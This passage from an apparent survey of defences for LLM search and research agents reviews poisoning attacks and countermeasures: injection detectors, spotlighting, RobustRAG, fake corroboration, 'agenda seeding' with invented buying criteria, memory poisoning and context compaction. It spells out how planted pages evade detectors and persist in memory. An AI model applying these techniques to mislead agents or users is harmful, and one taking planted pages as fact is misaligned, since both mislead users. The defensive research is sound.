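Developers can block sites that host user-generated content. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Despite the small drop, they conclude that blocking makes reports worse, arguing that the automatic score mostly reflects how well the model writes and does not capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. Only three of the 748 citations by OpenAI's Deep Research were to user-generated pages, so a commercial product can evidently work while rarely citing them. Strangers can still edit sites that the blocklist does not cover.

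Ranking is a milder option that keeps every page. Luo and Chen put pages from publishers and brands first, shops and marketplaces second, and user-generated pages last. On six open-weight models, this cut the share of answers recommending the fake product from 50.4% to 42.1%.

Page order matters because these models rely heavily on the first page they read. A single altered page in first place fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases, but the rate across the six models was 1% to 4% when the page was anywhere from second to tenth. More than half of the pages the search engine ranked first were user-generated.

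The test may understate how much ranking can help. Luo and Chen altered the top three pages regardless of type, and by their own classification only about a third of those pages were user-generated. Ranking user-generated pages lower could not help when the altered page came from a publisher. The same ranking might work better against an attacker who can post only on forums.

Other systems give each source an authority score. AuthRank, for example, computes scores from the links between sources, much as Google's PageRank does for web pages. This assumes that sources with high scores are hard to tamper with, and WARP breaks that assumption. A popular Reddit thread may score highly because of the site and years of earlier comments, and a sentence that a stranger added this morning gets the same score. If the site provides the age and author of each contribution, using them to score contributions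 separately would fit the threat better than scoring the whole page.

### Detecting instructions and manipulation

An injection detector checks each document for instructions aimed at the agent's model before the model reads it. The detector may be a small classifier or a second language model, and it can discard the whole document or remove only the instructions. CommandSans, for example, labels individual tokens and removes only instructions addressed to an AI system, so it keeps instructions meant for people, such as a recipe or a safety notice.

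Such detectors rely on the planted text looking like an instruction. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) describes an earlier test of a detector whose prompt included a few example attacks. The detector's detection rate was 84 percentage points lower when the injected instructions imitated the professional language of the surrounding document.

WARP is even harder to detect because its text contains no instructions for the model. The sentence about the restaurant tells diners where to eat, as many honest comments do, so a detector designed to allow advice to humans correctly lets it through. Injection detection also failed to catch the made-up evaluation metric that Luo and colleagues planted.

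Filters that look for odd text do no better. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 altered snippets with 300 genuine ones of the same length and found that the altered ones had slightly lower perplexity. Planted text written by a language model is more fluent than ordinary forum comments, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would mostly discard genuine text.

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with texts that sellers might write to make a language model rank their products first. A perplexity filter caught 2.8% of texts that gave step-by-step reasoning for choosing the product and 5.4% of fake customer reviews. A safety classifier caught at most 0.3%, since the texts manipulated the model through their meaning but contained nothing harmful.

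Their own detector uses a language model to rate how strongly a text relies on five kinds of persuasion: appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, unfavourable comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. It caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the attacks, which may have made them easier to recognise.

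The detector misses most texts that promote a product without arguing for it. It caught one of 120 texts that listed every conceivable use for the product, and 2.7% of those that added made-up statistics. It also did poorly on attacks that Yu and colleagues had shortened to the length of an honest listing, so it would probably miss most 13-word recommendations.

### The cost of false positives

A false positive rate of about 1% sounds low, but a research agent may read hundreds of pages. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of clean pages and its errors are independent, the chance that it drops at least one of 200 clean pages is

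1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

On average, the filter drops two pages. Keeping the chance of losing any page to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.026%, or one page in 3,900.

Losing two pages out of 200 does little harm if other pages contain the same facts, but it does more if one of the two was the only source for an unusual finding. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A screen that wrongly flags enthusiastic product reviews may drop none of the pages retrieved for a report on tax law but a dozen of those retrieved for a report on headphones.

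As with training data, most of the pages the screen drops may be clean. If one of 200 retrieved pages is poisoned, and the screen catches 90% of poisoned pages but also flags about 1% of clean ones, roughly two thirds of the pages it flags will be clean.

Moving flagged pages to the end of the list, rather than deleting them, does less harm to honest pages that are flagged by mistake. When Yu and colleagues did this with product listings, only 0.6% of honest items fell out of the top three as a result. Luo and Chen found that lower-placed pages have little influence, which suggests that moving flagged pages down would also remove much of the danger. It would help less with an agent like Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it received it.

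### Marking and rewriting documents

A developer can also keep every document and change how it appears to the model. Spotlighting puts special markers around retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Sandwiching repeats the user's instructions after the document. Paraphrasing has another model rewrite the document, in the hope of making any injected instructions less effective.

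Pai compared these methods on 122 tasks with real documents, including company filings, US regulations and medical abstracts. A language model wrote each task and an injected instruction worded to match the document. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Sandwiching | 18.9% | 91.0% |
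| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (a safety classifier) | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

Paraphrasing cut the success of similar attacks by 55% to 84% in Pai's earlier tests on artificial documents. On real documents, it had almost no effect on the attacks and removed useful detail. In one case, the rewriting model reduced a passage of sales figures to a remark about "substantial revenue growth", so the agent could not calculate anything from it.

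PARSE is Pai's attempt to rewrite documents without losing their facts. A language model first scores each document on how much it contains recommendations, instructions or claims of authority. Documents that score below 0.5 get a simple paraphrase. For the rest, the model scores every sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an injection, given the document's field, and lists the document's facts. Another model then rewrites the suspicious sentences and leaves those that score below 0.3 unchanged. If a final check finds that any listed fact is missing, the rewriting runs once more. PARSE keeps the scores, labels and facts with the cleaned document as a record of its provenance.

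PARSE had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, but the evidence is weak. Attacks succeeded 31 times without a defence, 23 times with spotlighting and 19 times with PARSE. Because Pai made seven comparisons, the threshold for significance was a p-value below 0.0071, and PARSE's was 0.014. Only Llama Guard 4 met that threshold, but it also stopped the agent from completing more than a quarter of its ordinary tasks. Spotlighting adds almost no overhead and did nearly as well as PARSE, so it is the more obvious first step.

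PARSE also sent 59% of the documents to the simple paraphrase, which had shown no measurable benefit. Pai did not keep the results of individual trials, so he could not check whether the successful attacks came from those documents. The full treatment costs about one cent per document, which is cheap for a company's own archive but would add about $2 to a research run that reads 200 new pages.

All of these methods deal with instructions, and the false email about Thursday's supplier review contains none. Marking the email as data doesn't help, because the agent is supposed to take information from data. PARSE might even help preserve the false claim, because if its model listed the cancellation among the email's facts, the final check would ensure that the rewritten text included it.

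### Models trained to ignore instructions in data

Markers work only if the model follows them, which ordinary training does not guarantee. StruQ fine-tunes a model on inputs with separate sections for instructions and data, and teaches it to follow only instructions in the instruction section. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore an injected instruction. The instruction hierarchy teaches the model to prioritise instructions by their source.

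This needs no extra screening step when the agent runs, but the developer must be able to retrain the model. It also assumes that users never want the agent to follow instructions in a document, but the user with the to-do email did. Wang and colleagues reviewed four defences that fine-tune the model and classified all four as suited only to tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full.

They argue that common benchmarks hide this drawback because most of their tasks can be done without following anything in the retrieved text, so a defence can score well by making the agent disregard that text. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds on tasks that require the agent to follow something in the retrieved text, and none combined strong protection with usefulness and speed.

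### Why tests with fixed attacks overstate protection

Adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken published defences against prompt injection, according to studies that Luo and colleagues cite.

Tests with fixed attacks don't account for a real attacker's ability to keep rewriting the text and plant only a version that passes. The same problem affects screens for training data. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. The attacker needs a way to test the versions, such as a copy of the screen, and many screens are public.

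Fourteen of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' review automate this kind of search. Tests of defences still rely mainly on handwritten attack templates, and Wang and colleagues say this creates a "false sense of security". Pai has not tested PARSE against adaptive attacks and warns that an attacker could keep a document's score below 0.5, or word an instruction so that PARSE records it as a fact and preserves it.

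Yu and colleagues found that a simple length limit caught 87% of their reasoning texts and 80% of the fake reviews, with 1.1% false positives, because the attacks were much longer than honest listings. When they shortened the attacks to the length of honest listings, the same check did no better than chance. But the shortened attacks got the product into the top three in fewer than 20% of cases, compared with 51% at full length. A screen that attackers know how to evade can therefore still reduce the damage if evading it forces them to use less persuasive text.

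## Drawing conclusions when some sources are poisoned

Screening misses some poisoned documents, so an agent often has to answer from a mix of clean and poisoned ones. Several defences limit how much any one document can influence the answer. They work when enough clean documents address the question, but an attacker may only need to outnumber those documents on the one point that decides the answer.

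### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so a single planted passage can affect how it uses the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
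2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer does not raise its count.
3. The program discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

A poisoned passage can therefore raise the count of any keyword by at most one. The threshold is min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3, so a keyword has to appear in at least a fifth of the n answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer.

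Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph or longer. A second version of RobustRAG therefore combines the passages one token at a time. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token from each passage separately, and a program adds up each token's probabilities. If the token with the highest total leads the runner-up by more than a set margin, the program uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any passages. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a poisoned passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

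### The guarantee and its limits

Suppose an attacker controls k′ of the k retrieved passages. The attacker can write anything in them, place them anywhere in the ranking, and know the question, the model and the defence. Let M(r, a) be the score of a response r when the correct answer is a. The defence is τ-robust for that question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ

for every response r′ that the attacker could cause.

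Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case, because RobustRAG can take a majority vote. If the leading answer is more than k′ votes ahead among the k − k′ clean passages, the attacker can't change the result, because the k′ poisoned passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. With ten passages, one of them poisoned, a lead of two votes among the nine clean ones is enough.

For keywords, a program counts those that come from the clean passages. Any keyword whose count is at or above the threshold stays whatever the attacker does, and any whose count is more than k′ below it is dropped. The attacker can determine whether the keywords in between stay, so the program generates a final answer for every combination of them and takes the worst score as τ. If there are more than 15 such keywords, it sets τ to zero instead.

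Such a guarantee is possible only if the honest passages that address the question outnumber the poisoned ones. Otherwise, as Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone.

With one poisoned passage in ten, RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly. For short-answer questions, the figure was 31% to 38% on one standard set and 26% to 36% on another. With five poisoned passages in ten, it fell to zero. These are worst-case figures that cover any passage an attacker could write, so RobustRAG does better against actual attacks. Prompt injection and PoisonedRAG's planted texts succeeded in 37% to 100% of cases without the defence and in at most 15% with it.

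RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It reduced accuracy only slightly on short questions, but when one model wrote biographies, the average quality score fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with keywords and to 71.2 with the better of two token-by-token settings. The models tested are all old now, and each test set had at most 100 questions. RobustRAG also assumes that a single passage can answer the question. If an answer requires one fact from each of two pages, the model may reply "I don't know" to both. Putting several passages in each group would help, but one poisoned passage could then spoil a whole group.

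### An example with ten passages

Suppose a user asks when the city library will reopen. The search returns ten pages, of which six correctly say May and four don't mention the date. An attacker plants pages that say July, each replacing a page that said May. RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if at least three answers contain it.

| Poisoned pages | Answers with "May" | Answers with "July" | "I don't know" | Keywords kept |
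|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | May |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | May |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | May, July |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | July |

With two poisoned pages, the attack fails because "July" doesn't reach the threshold. With three, the model receives both months and has no good way to choose between them, because RobustRAG lists the keywords alphabetically without their counts. With four, "July" is the only month left, even though six of the ten pages are not poisoned.

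The four poisoned pages succeed only because they name the same month. If each had named a different month, neither those months nor "May" would have survived, and the agent would have given no answer instead of a false one.

A threshold of three is stricter than the default set by Xiang and colleagues. Under that default, a keyword would need to appear in only a fifth of the example's six answers that name a month, which rounds up to two, so two poisoned pages could get "July" onto the list. A higher threshold keeps out more false keywords but also removes true ones that few pages mention.

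### Filtering by similarity or prior knowledge

Luo and colleagues describe two other systems that try to identify the bad passages instead of limiting the influence of every passage. TrustRAG groups passages into clusters and uses the clusters to filter them, and Astute RAG resolves conflicts between the passages and what the model learned in training.

Clustering makes sense because texts planted for the same question are likely to be similar. But honest texts can be just as similar, for example when many newspapers print the same agency report, and an attacker can make planted texts look different by writing one as a review and another as a forum thread.

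A model can use prior knowledge to judge which of two conflicting passages is right only if it already knows something about the subject. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 answered 61% of one set of short questions correctly with retrieved passages but only 2% without them. A model that depends so heavily on retrieval can rarely make that judgement from memory.

According to Luo and colleagues, both systems, like RobustRAG, implicitly assume that most of the retrieved passages have not been poisoned. Later attacks target this assumption.

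### One bad website, or one in every search

A single unreliable website can be enough to mislead a search agent. In SafeSearch, a red-teaming study that Luo and colleagues review, Dong and colleagues added one unreliable website, written by a language model, to real search results. They ran 300 test cases on three kinds of search agent, and in the worst setup the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time. False claims that were hard to verify did the most damage, probably because few honest pages address such claims. Little in the search results then contradicts the planted site, even when other sites heavily outnumber it.

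Many rounds of searching can dilute the effect of one planted page. Breadcrumbing, an attack by Li and colleagues, avoids this by adding one planted result to every search the agent makes and coordinating the results to support each other, which makes the attack much more successful. The attacker needs more than a website to do this, and might use advertising slots, a compromised search service or a malicious search tool.

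If one of the ten results in each search is planted, an agent that searches 20 times sees 20 planted pages that agree with each other. RobustRAG's guarantee can hold when one passage in ten is poisoned, but only for a fixed question and a single retrieval, so it does not cover an agent that writes its next query based on what it has just read.

Planted pages can look like independent support without linking to each other. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which an institution's brief, a forum thread and a news article recommend the same product without mentioning one another. In another test, a review cites a planted finding and a forum thread then cites both. Coordination seems to matter more than the number of pages, since *EcoGEO* (2026) reports that a set of pages built to work together outperformed pages optimised separately.

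### Whether agents notice false corroboration

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HAE-GEO, a benchmark that tests how agents respond when a false claim appears to have more support. It has 72,039 real web pages, plus 770 poisoned pages that promote invented brands. The poisoned pages come in three versions. The first asserts the claim, as a personal post might. The second works the claim into a buying guide or review. The third adds ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback that seem to back it up. The versions use the same brands, claims and number of pages, and differ only in presentation.

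Bi and colleagues had ten agents answer 120 shopping questions. They counted an agent as fooled if it had seen a poisoned page and described the fake brand favourably in its final answer, even if only as "worth considering". Bare assertions fooled the agents in 27% to 60% of cases, while apparent evidence fooled them in 32% to 69%. Apparent evidence fooled eight of the ten agents more often than bare assertions did. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29.7% to 51.6%.

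They then added a prompt warning the agents about poisoned evidence. With it, the ten agents obtained new evidence about the brand from a page outside the attacker's control in about 17% of runs, up from about 2%. The agents checked equally often at all three levels, but still fell for bare assertions in 28.6% of cases and for apparent evidence in 38.6%. The prompt's effect varied widely between agents. With apparent evidence, it cut the rate at which Kimi-K3 was fooled from 35.9% to 18.8%, but GPT-5.6-sol's only from 46.8% to 42.9%.

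With the warning, only 23 of Bi and colleagues' runs showed an agent accepting the fake brand and then finding independent evidence about it. The agent dropped the brand in 17 of them. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself, but in this small sample it usually did. The problem seems to be that agents seldom checked a false claim once they had accepted it.

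The warning also led agents to make 1.8 more tool calls per question and use about a quarter more tokens on average, and it made their answers slightly less useful. Letting two models that had received the warning reason before they answered lowered the fooled rate further, from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi-K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

### The agenda seeding experiment

An attacker can also change which facts seem to matter. Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call agenda seeding, in which planted pages introduce a new buying criterion on which the attacker's product does well. They made 3,520 research runs in an offline sandbox.

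The sandbox covers 20 real product categories, such as robot vacuums and portable power stations. Each category has five invented products with fixed scores on four ordinary criteria. One product leads on three of them and is the correct choice. The attacker promotes the product that ranks third. A language model wrote 18 honest pages for each category. In a "sparse" version, the category under test has only six of these pages, as a niche topic might.

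The research agent starts with three queries, reads the results, takes notes and writes follow-up queries. After three rounds of searching, it writes a short report that ranks the products and names a top pick. Luo and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.

Each attack used three new pages on three different websites. In direct promotion, all three pages called the attacker's product the best overall. Another version added a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend the product.

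Agenda seeding used three pages, none of which contained an instruction to the agent. The first was a buying guide that agreed with mainstream opinion and did not mention the attacker's product. One passage in it described an invented measure, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for power stations, as something reviewers often overlook. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, said that the attacker's product led on this measure.

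| Attack | Attacker's product is top pick, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product is top pick, 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Direct promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Direct promotion with an instruction | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Without an attack, the agent chose the correct product in every run. Under agenda seeding, it did so in 80% of runs when there were 18 honest pages and in 64% when there were six. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

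Direct promotion failed even though the agent read the promotional pages every time and nearly always cited them. Honest pages outnumbered planted ones by 18 to three, or six to three in the sparse version. The honest pages contradicted the promotional ones, and the models followed the majority. But only the three planted pages mentioned the invented measure, so nothing contradicted the attacker on that point.

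The agent's follow-up searches could lead it to more of the attacker's pages. It wrote a follow-up query about the invented measure in 72% of runs with 18 honest pages and 88% of runs with six. With 18 honest pages, limiting the agent to one round of searching cut the attack's success rate from 12.5% to 6.2% for Qwen and DeepSeek, but the difference was not statistically significant. The attack did not depend on these queries, because first-round queries often found the planted pages too, especially when there were only six honest pages.

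With six honest pages, the attack succeeded in 47.5% of runs on Qwen, 30% on Kimi and 7.5% on DeepSeek. DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report but seldom based the ranking on it.

### Four defences against agenda seeding

Luo and colleagues tested four defences on Qwen and DeepSeek, with 160 runs for each figure below.

| Defence | Attacker's product is top pick | Correct pick under attack | Correct pick without an attack |
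|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Verification prompting | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

**Injection detection** had no effect, because the pages contained no instructions to detect. It did stop the version of direct promotion that included an instruction, but used about 69% more tokens per run.

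**Query anchoring** discards follow-up queries that differ too much in meaning from the user's question. A program compares the meanings the way a retriever does. In an earlier test of only ten questions, against a different attack, anchoring cut the share of contaminated results from 38.5% to 18.3%. Here, it blocked 39% of the queries about the invented measure and 9% of the queries in runs without an attack. A stricter limit would have blocked many more legitimate queries, because asking about the stability of a power station is a reasonable way to research power stations. The agent also found many of the planted pages through ordinary queries, which anchoring is meant to let through.

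**Verification prompting** tells the agent to compare sources, distrust measures that only a few sources report, and base its conclusions on claims with several independent sources. It was the most effective of the four at stopping the attack. On Kimi, which Luo and colleagues tested separately in 20 runs, it reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to zero. But it also made the agent doubt honest sources. The agent gave no top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one.

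Luo and colleagues conclude that the prompt works mainly by making the agent draw fewer conclusions. This is a drawback, but declining to choose is often better than recommending the wrong product. When the agent did choose under attack, it was right about 85% of the time with the defence and roughly 73% without it. A user who can look further into an undecided question might well prefer the cautious agent, but it would be less useful to an automated purchasing system that needs an answer every time.

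Luo and colleagues propose **provenance tagging**, in which a program watches for follow-up queries about a named concept that only one website has mentioned so far. It labels any page the agent first finds through such a query as coming from a single source, and tells the agent not to base its conclusion on those pages alone. They reason that every page found by searching for an invented measure will mention it, so those pages are not independent evidence that the measure matters.

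Tagging prevented the attack in eight runs and never caused a new failure. It did not reduce correct picks on clean data, and it applied a label by mistake only 3.8% of the time. But it took effect in 21.2% of the attacked runs. If the agent finds both the buying guide and the technical explainer in the first round, two websites have already mentioned the measure, so the program no longer treats it as a single-source concept.

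An attacker who knows the rule can make this more likely. Luo and colleagues replaced the explainer with a second buying guide on another website, so that two sites introduced the measure from the start. The attack then succeeded in 18.8% of runs without tagging and 17.5% with it, a difference of two runs. Verification prompting still reduced the rate to 6.9%. Tagging is vulnerable to this attack because it counts websites, and one person can own several. Luo and colleagues suggest looking instead at links between publishers, the history of each page and when a concept first appeared. A long and plausible history is harder to produce on demand than a new website.

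Tagging also works only if the model acts on the labels. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested labels in a simpler setting, where a coding agent chooses between two software packages. The description of one package falsely says its rival is no longer maintained. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. Labelling each description as its publisher's statement made no difference, because the agent repeated the label and then relied on the claim anyway.

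Removing the false sentence worked much better. Louck and colleagues built a program that checks whether a publisher owns the package that a claim is about, and deletes the claim if not. On 13 other agents, this reduced the attack's success from 50.7% of decisions to 10.3%. The program doesn't need to determine whether the claim is true. It can check ownership because a package registry records who publishes what. The same rule would not work for product reviews, because reviewers are supposed to discuss other people's products. The rule also doesn't cover invented criteria, since these make no claim about a rival.

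### How far the sandbox results generalise

Luo and colleagues say their results show the attack is feasible, but they do not estimate how often it would succeed against real systems. Several features of the sandbox probably made it easier. Because the products were invented, the models had no prior information about their reputations to weigh against the planted pages. The search tool ranked a few hundred pages by matching words, and the agent read at least one of the attacker's pages in 99% or more of agenda seeding runs. On the real web, planted pages would compete with far more material in the search results. The models also ran with reasoning mode off, and Bi and colleagues found that reasoning helps agents resist poisoned evidence.

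Other features may have made the attack harder. The correct product led on three of the four criteria, but real products are often closer, so a weaker attack might change the result. The attacker also had only three pages. Two of the three models were more vulnerable when there were fewer honest pages, and niche products with few independent reviews are common on the web.

Of these results, the low success rate of direct promotion may generalise least. The products in Luo and colleagues' sandbox already had honest reviews that contradicted the promotion, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent named the attacker's product as its top pick. In HAE-GEO, which promoted invented brands and counted any favourable mention as a success, bare assertions fooled each agent in more than a quarter of cases.

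Something similar happened outside the laboratory in the Chinese television investigation of March 2026. The programme invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published many fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Because the product did not exist, there were no honest reviews to contradict the fake ones.

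## Protecting an agent's stored memory

A poisoned page that gets past the screens can spoil the answer to one question. If the agent saves what it read, the page can also affect answers weeks later. Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious text that an agent stores and later treats as its own knowledge.

### From a web page to an answer weeks later

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as a repeating cycle. When session t ends, the memory system updates its store,

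Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ),

where τₜ is the record of the session, including everything the agent's tools returned. The operation U may copy text, extract facts from it, summarise it or merge it with older entries. When the next request xₜ₊₁ arrives, the system retrieves the text ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁) that seems relevant and places it in the context with the request.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent comes to write a memory. Text the agent reads may contain an instruction to remember a statement. Its system prompt may instruct it to save whatever seems useful. The program may summarise a session that has grown too long or has ended. The agent may also turn a completed task into a procedure for next time.

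Suppose a user asks an agent how to export invoices from the firm's accounting program. One page the agent reads contains a false claim that the program's maker will stop security updates in March. The agent answers the question and, because its system prompt encourages saving useful facts, stores the note "Accounting program: security updates end in March". Six weeks later, the user asks which software licences to renew. The memory system retrieves the note, and the agent advises replacing the program. By then the web page is no longer in the context, and the note looks like something the agent established itself.

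### How long planted memories last

Yang and colleagues chained AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of sessions and added an attacker's instruction to a single tool result in each sequence. They tested five memory systems. On sequences within one field, such as banking, four systems stored some form of the instruction at least 97% of the time. In later sessions, the agent carried it out 8% to 21% of the time, depending on the system. After a language model had tuned the instruction to each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

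In four of the five systems, the instruction also affected tasks outside the field it was written for, but less often. The effect weakened when the store already held about 48 harmless conversations: later sessions carried out the instruction at most 5.3% of the time, although one system still did so at least once in 45% of runs.

Dash and colleagues' tests are closer to the accounting example because they include false facts that contain no instruction. They ran 3,240 tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. Across all kinds of attack, OpenClaw stored the poison in 34.25% of tests and Hermes in 66.67%. When the poison was a plausible false statement, OpenClaw stored it 8.3% of the time, and 5.9% of those memories influenced a later session. For Hermes, the figures were 64.5% and 42.1%. Multiplying each agent's two rates gives the chance that a planted fact affects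 a later session, which is about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes.

Hermes saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviour that makes memory useful on long tasks also makes it easier to poison.

Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which Microsoft's security researchers describe people manipulating AI memory for profit. They also cite incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

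### Limiting and checking what the agent writes

The simplest control is a narrow rule about what the agent may save. A rule that allowed only the user's own statements and the results of completed tasks would have kept the note about security updates out of the store. The agent would then have to look up such facts each time it needed them, which is slower but gives it a chance to find a correction.

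A developer who wants the agent to save more can check each entry before it is saved. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a filter that checks for suspicious phrases, uses a language model to assess unclear cases and combines the results into a trust score. The agent saves only entries that score above a threshold. *MEMSAD* (2026) instead checks for statistical anomalies, which takes about 2 milliseconds per entry.

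Both judge the content, so they are weaker when the content looks normal. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection detectors on memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signals such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

Checks also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on harmless conversations. A language model that screened each message before the agent saved anything blocked 0.4% of the messages. Another check, which judged memories after retrieval, dropped only 2.2% of them, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, only two removals were justified. Neither check measurably reduced answer accuracy, and all four defences together increased token use by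 4.5%.

The second check used only a short note extracted from a message, without the message itself, and was repeated each time the note came up. This is a reason to check entries while their source is still visible. But Bhowmik used different prompts for the two checks, so the timing may not explain the whole difference.

### Separate stores and expiry dates

If one store serves a whole company, a page that one employee's agent reads can affect everyone's answers. A separate store for each user confines the damage to that user. Yang and colleagues' results suggest also separating memory by kind of work, since an entry planted during one kind of work can affect another. But the agent then can't carry useful knowledge between them, such as a travel preference it learned while managing a calendar.

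Some teams of agents need a shared memory store. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) checks entries when an agent writes, retrieves or promotes them, and again when another agent reuses them, but it needs reliable records of where the entries came from. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for signs of coordination in the entries' metadata, which may expose an attacker who controls several accounts.

An expiry date limits how long a false memory can do harm. The note about security updates could expire after 30 days, before the user asks about licences. *MemGuard* (2026) retires stale and conflicting entries to improve performance, and this could also remove some poison. However, an agent that uses a false memory may copy it into a new entry. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tuned instructions, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved these copies, with or without the original. A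 copy should therefore keep the expiry date of its source. Otherwise, each new copy will extend the life of the false memory.

### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (2025) looks for memories that lead to unusual conclusions. The model works through the task several times, each time using a different related memory. A-MemGuard measures how far each line of reasoning departs from the others and discards the memories behind any that depart too far. It also stores what went wrong as a "lesson", apart from the ordinary memories, and checks these lessons before later actions.

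A-MemGuard checks memories the agent has already retrieved, and can catch one that looks harmless until the agent applies it to a particular task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stopped more than 95% of attacks and reduced throughput by about 15%, but incorrectly describes it as a check made before memories are written.

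Like RobustRAG, A-MemGuard depends on honest entries outnumbering planted ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that fills the store with forged entries that agree with each other, so the honest ones look anomalous. A-MemGuard also needs more than one memory to compare, and the store in the accounting example contains only one note about security updates. *MemForm* (2026) tests an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the comparison when there is only one memory.

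Attackers can also manipulate the lessons a defence stores. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of attack on another defence that learns from attacks. The attacker uses an attack to make the defence learn a rule that blocks that attack but also stops the agent from doing legitimate work.

### Undoing a poisoned memory

If a memory system keeps earlier versions of its store, a developer can go back to one from before an attack. Vectorize's *How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning* describes OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, which sits between an agent and its memory store. The tool screens reads and writes, uses hashes to detect tampering, and takes snapshots that a developer can restore.

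Rolling back to a snapshot from before the poisoning removes the false note and any later copies of it, but also every good memory written since. Deleting only the false note keeps the good memories but may leave copies behind. To find those copies, the system needs a record of which entries the agent derived from which. *MemLineage* (2026) keeps such a record, with signed entries and a history that auditors can check. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes selective forgetting as another way to repair a poisoned store.

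These repairs start only after someone notices the problem. They also don't correct past answers, so the developer should check the logs to see which users received advice based on the false note.

### When a summary takes the place of the user's words

Poisoned data can also persist within one long session. In a step called compaction, when the context is nearly full, the program has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, 2026). Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message.

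This matters for permission systems that infer what is allowed from the user's request. Fei and colleagues had Progent draft a new policy for every request, because the agent completed 41 of 60 second tasks that way and only 7 with a policy fixed at the start. After compaction, Progent treated the summary as the user's own words.

In one test, the user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by an attacker, gives a different account number but contains no instruction. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies that GPT-4o drafted from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, and those that GPT-5.5 drafted allowed it in 59%. Policies drafted from the user's own messages never allowed it.

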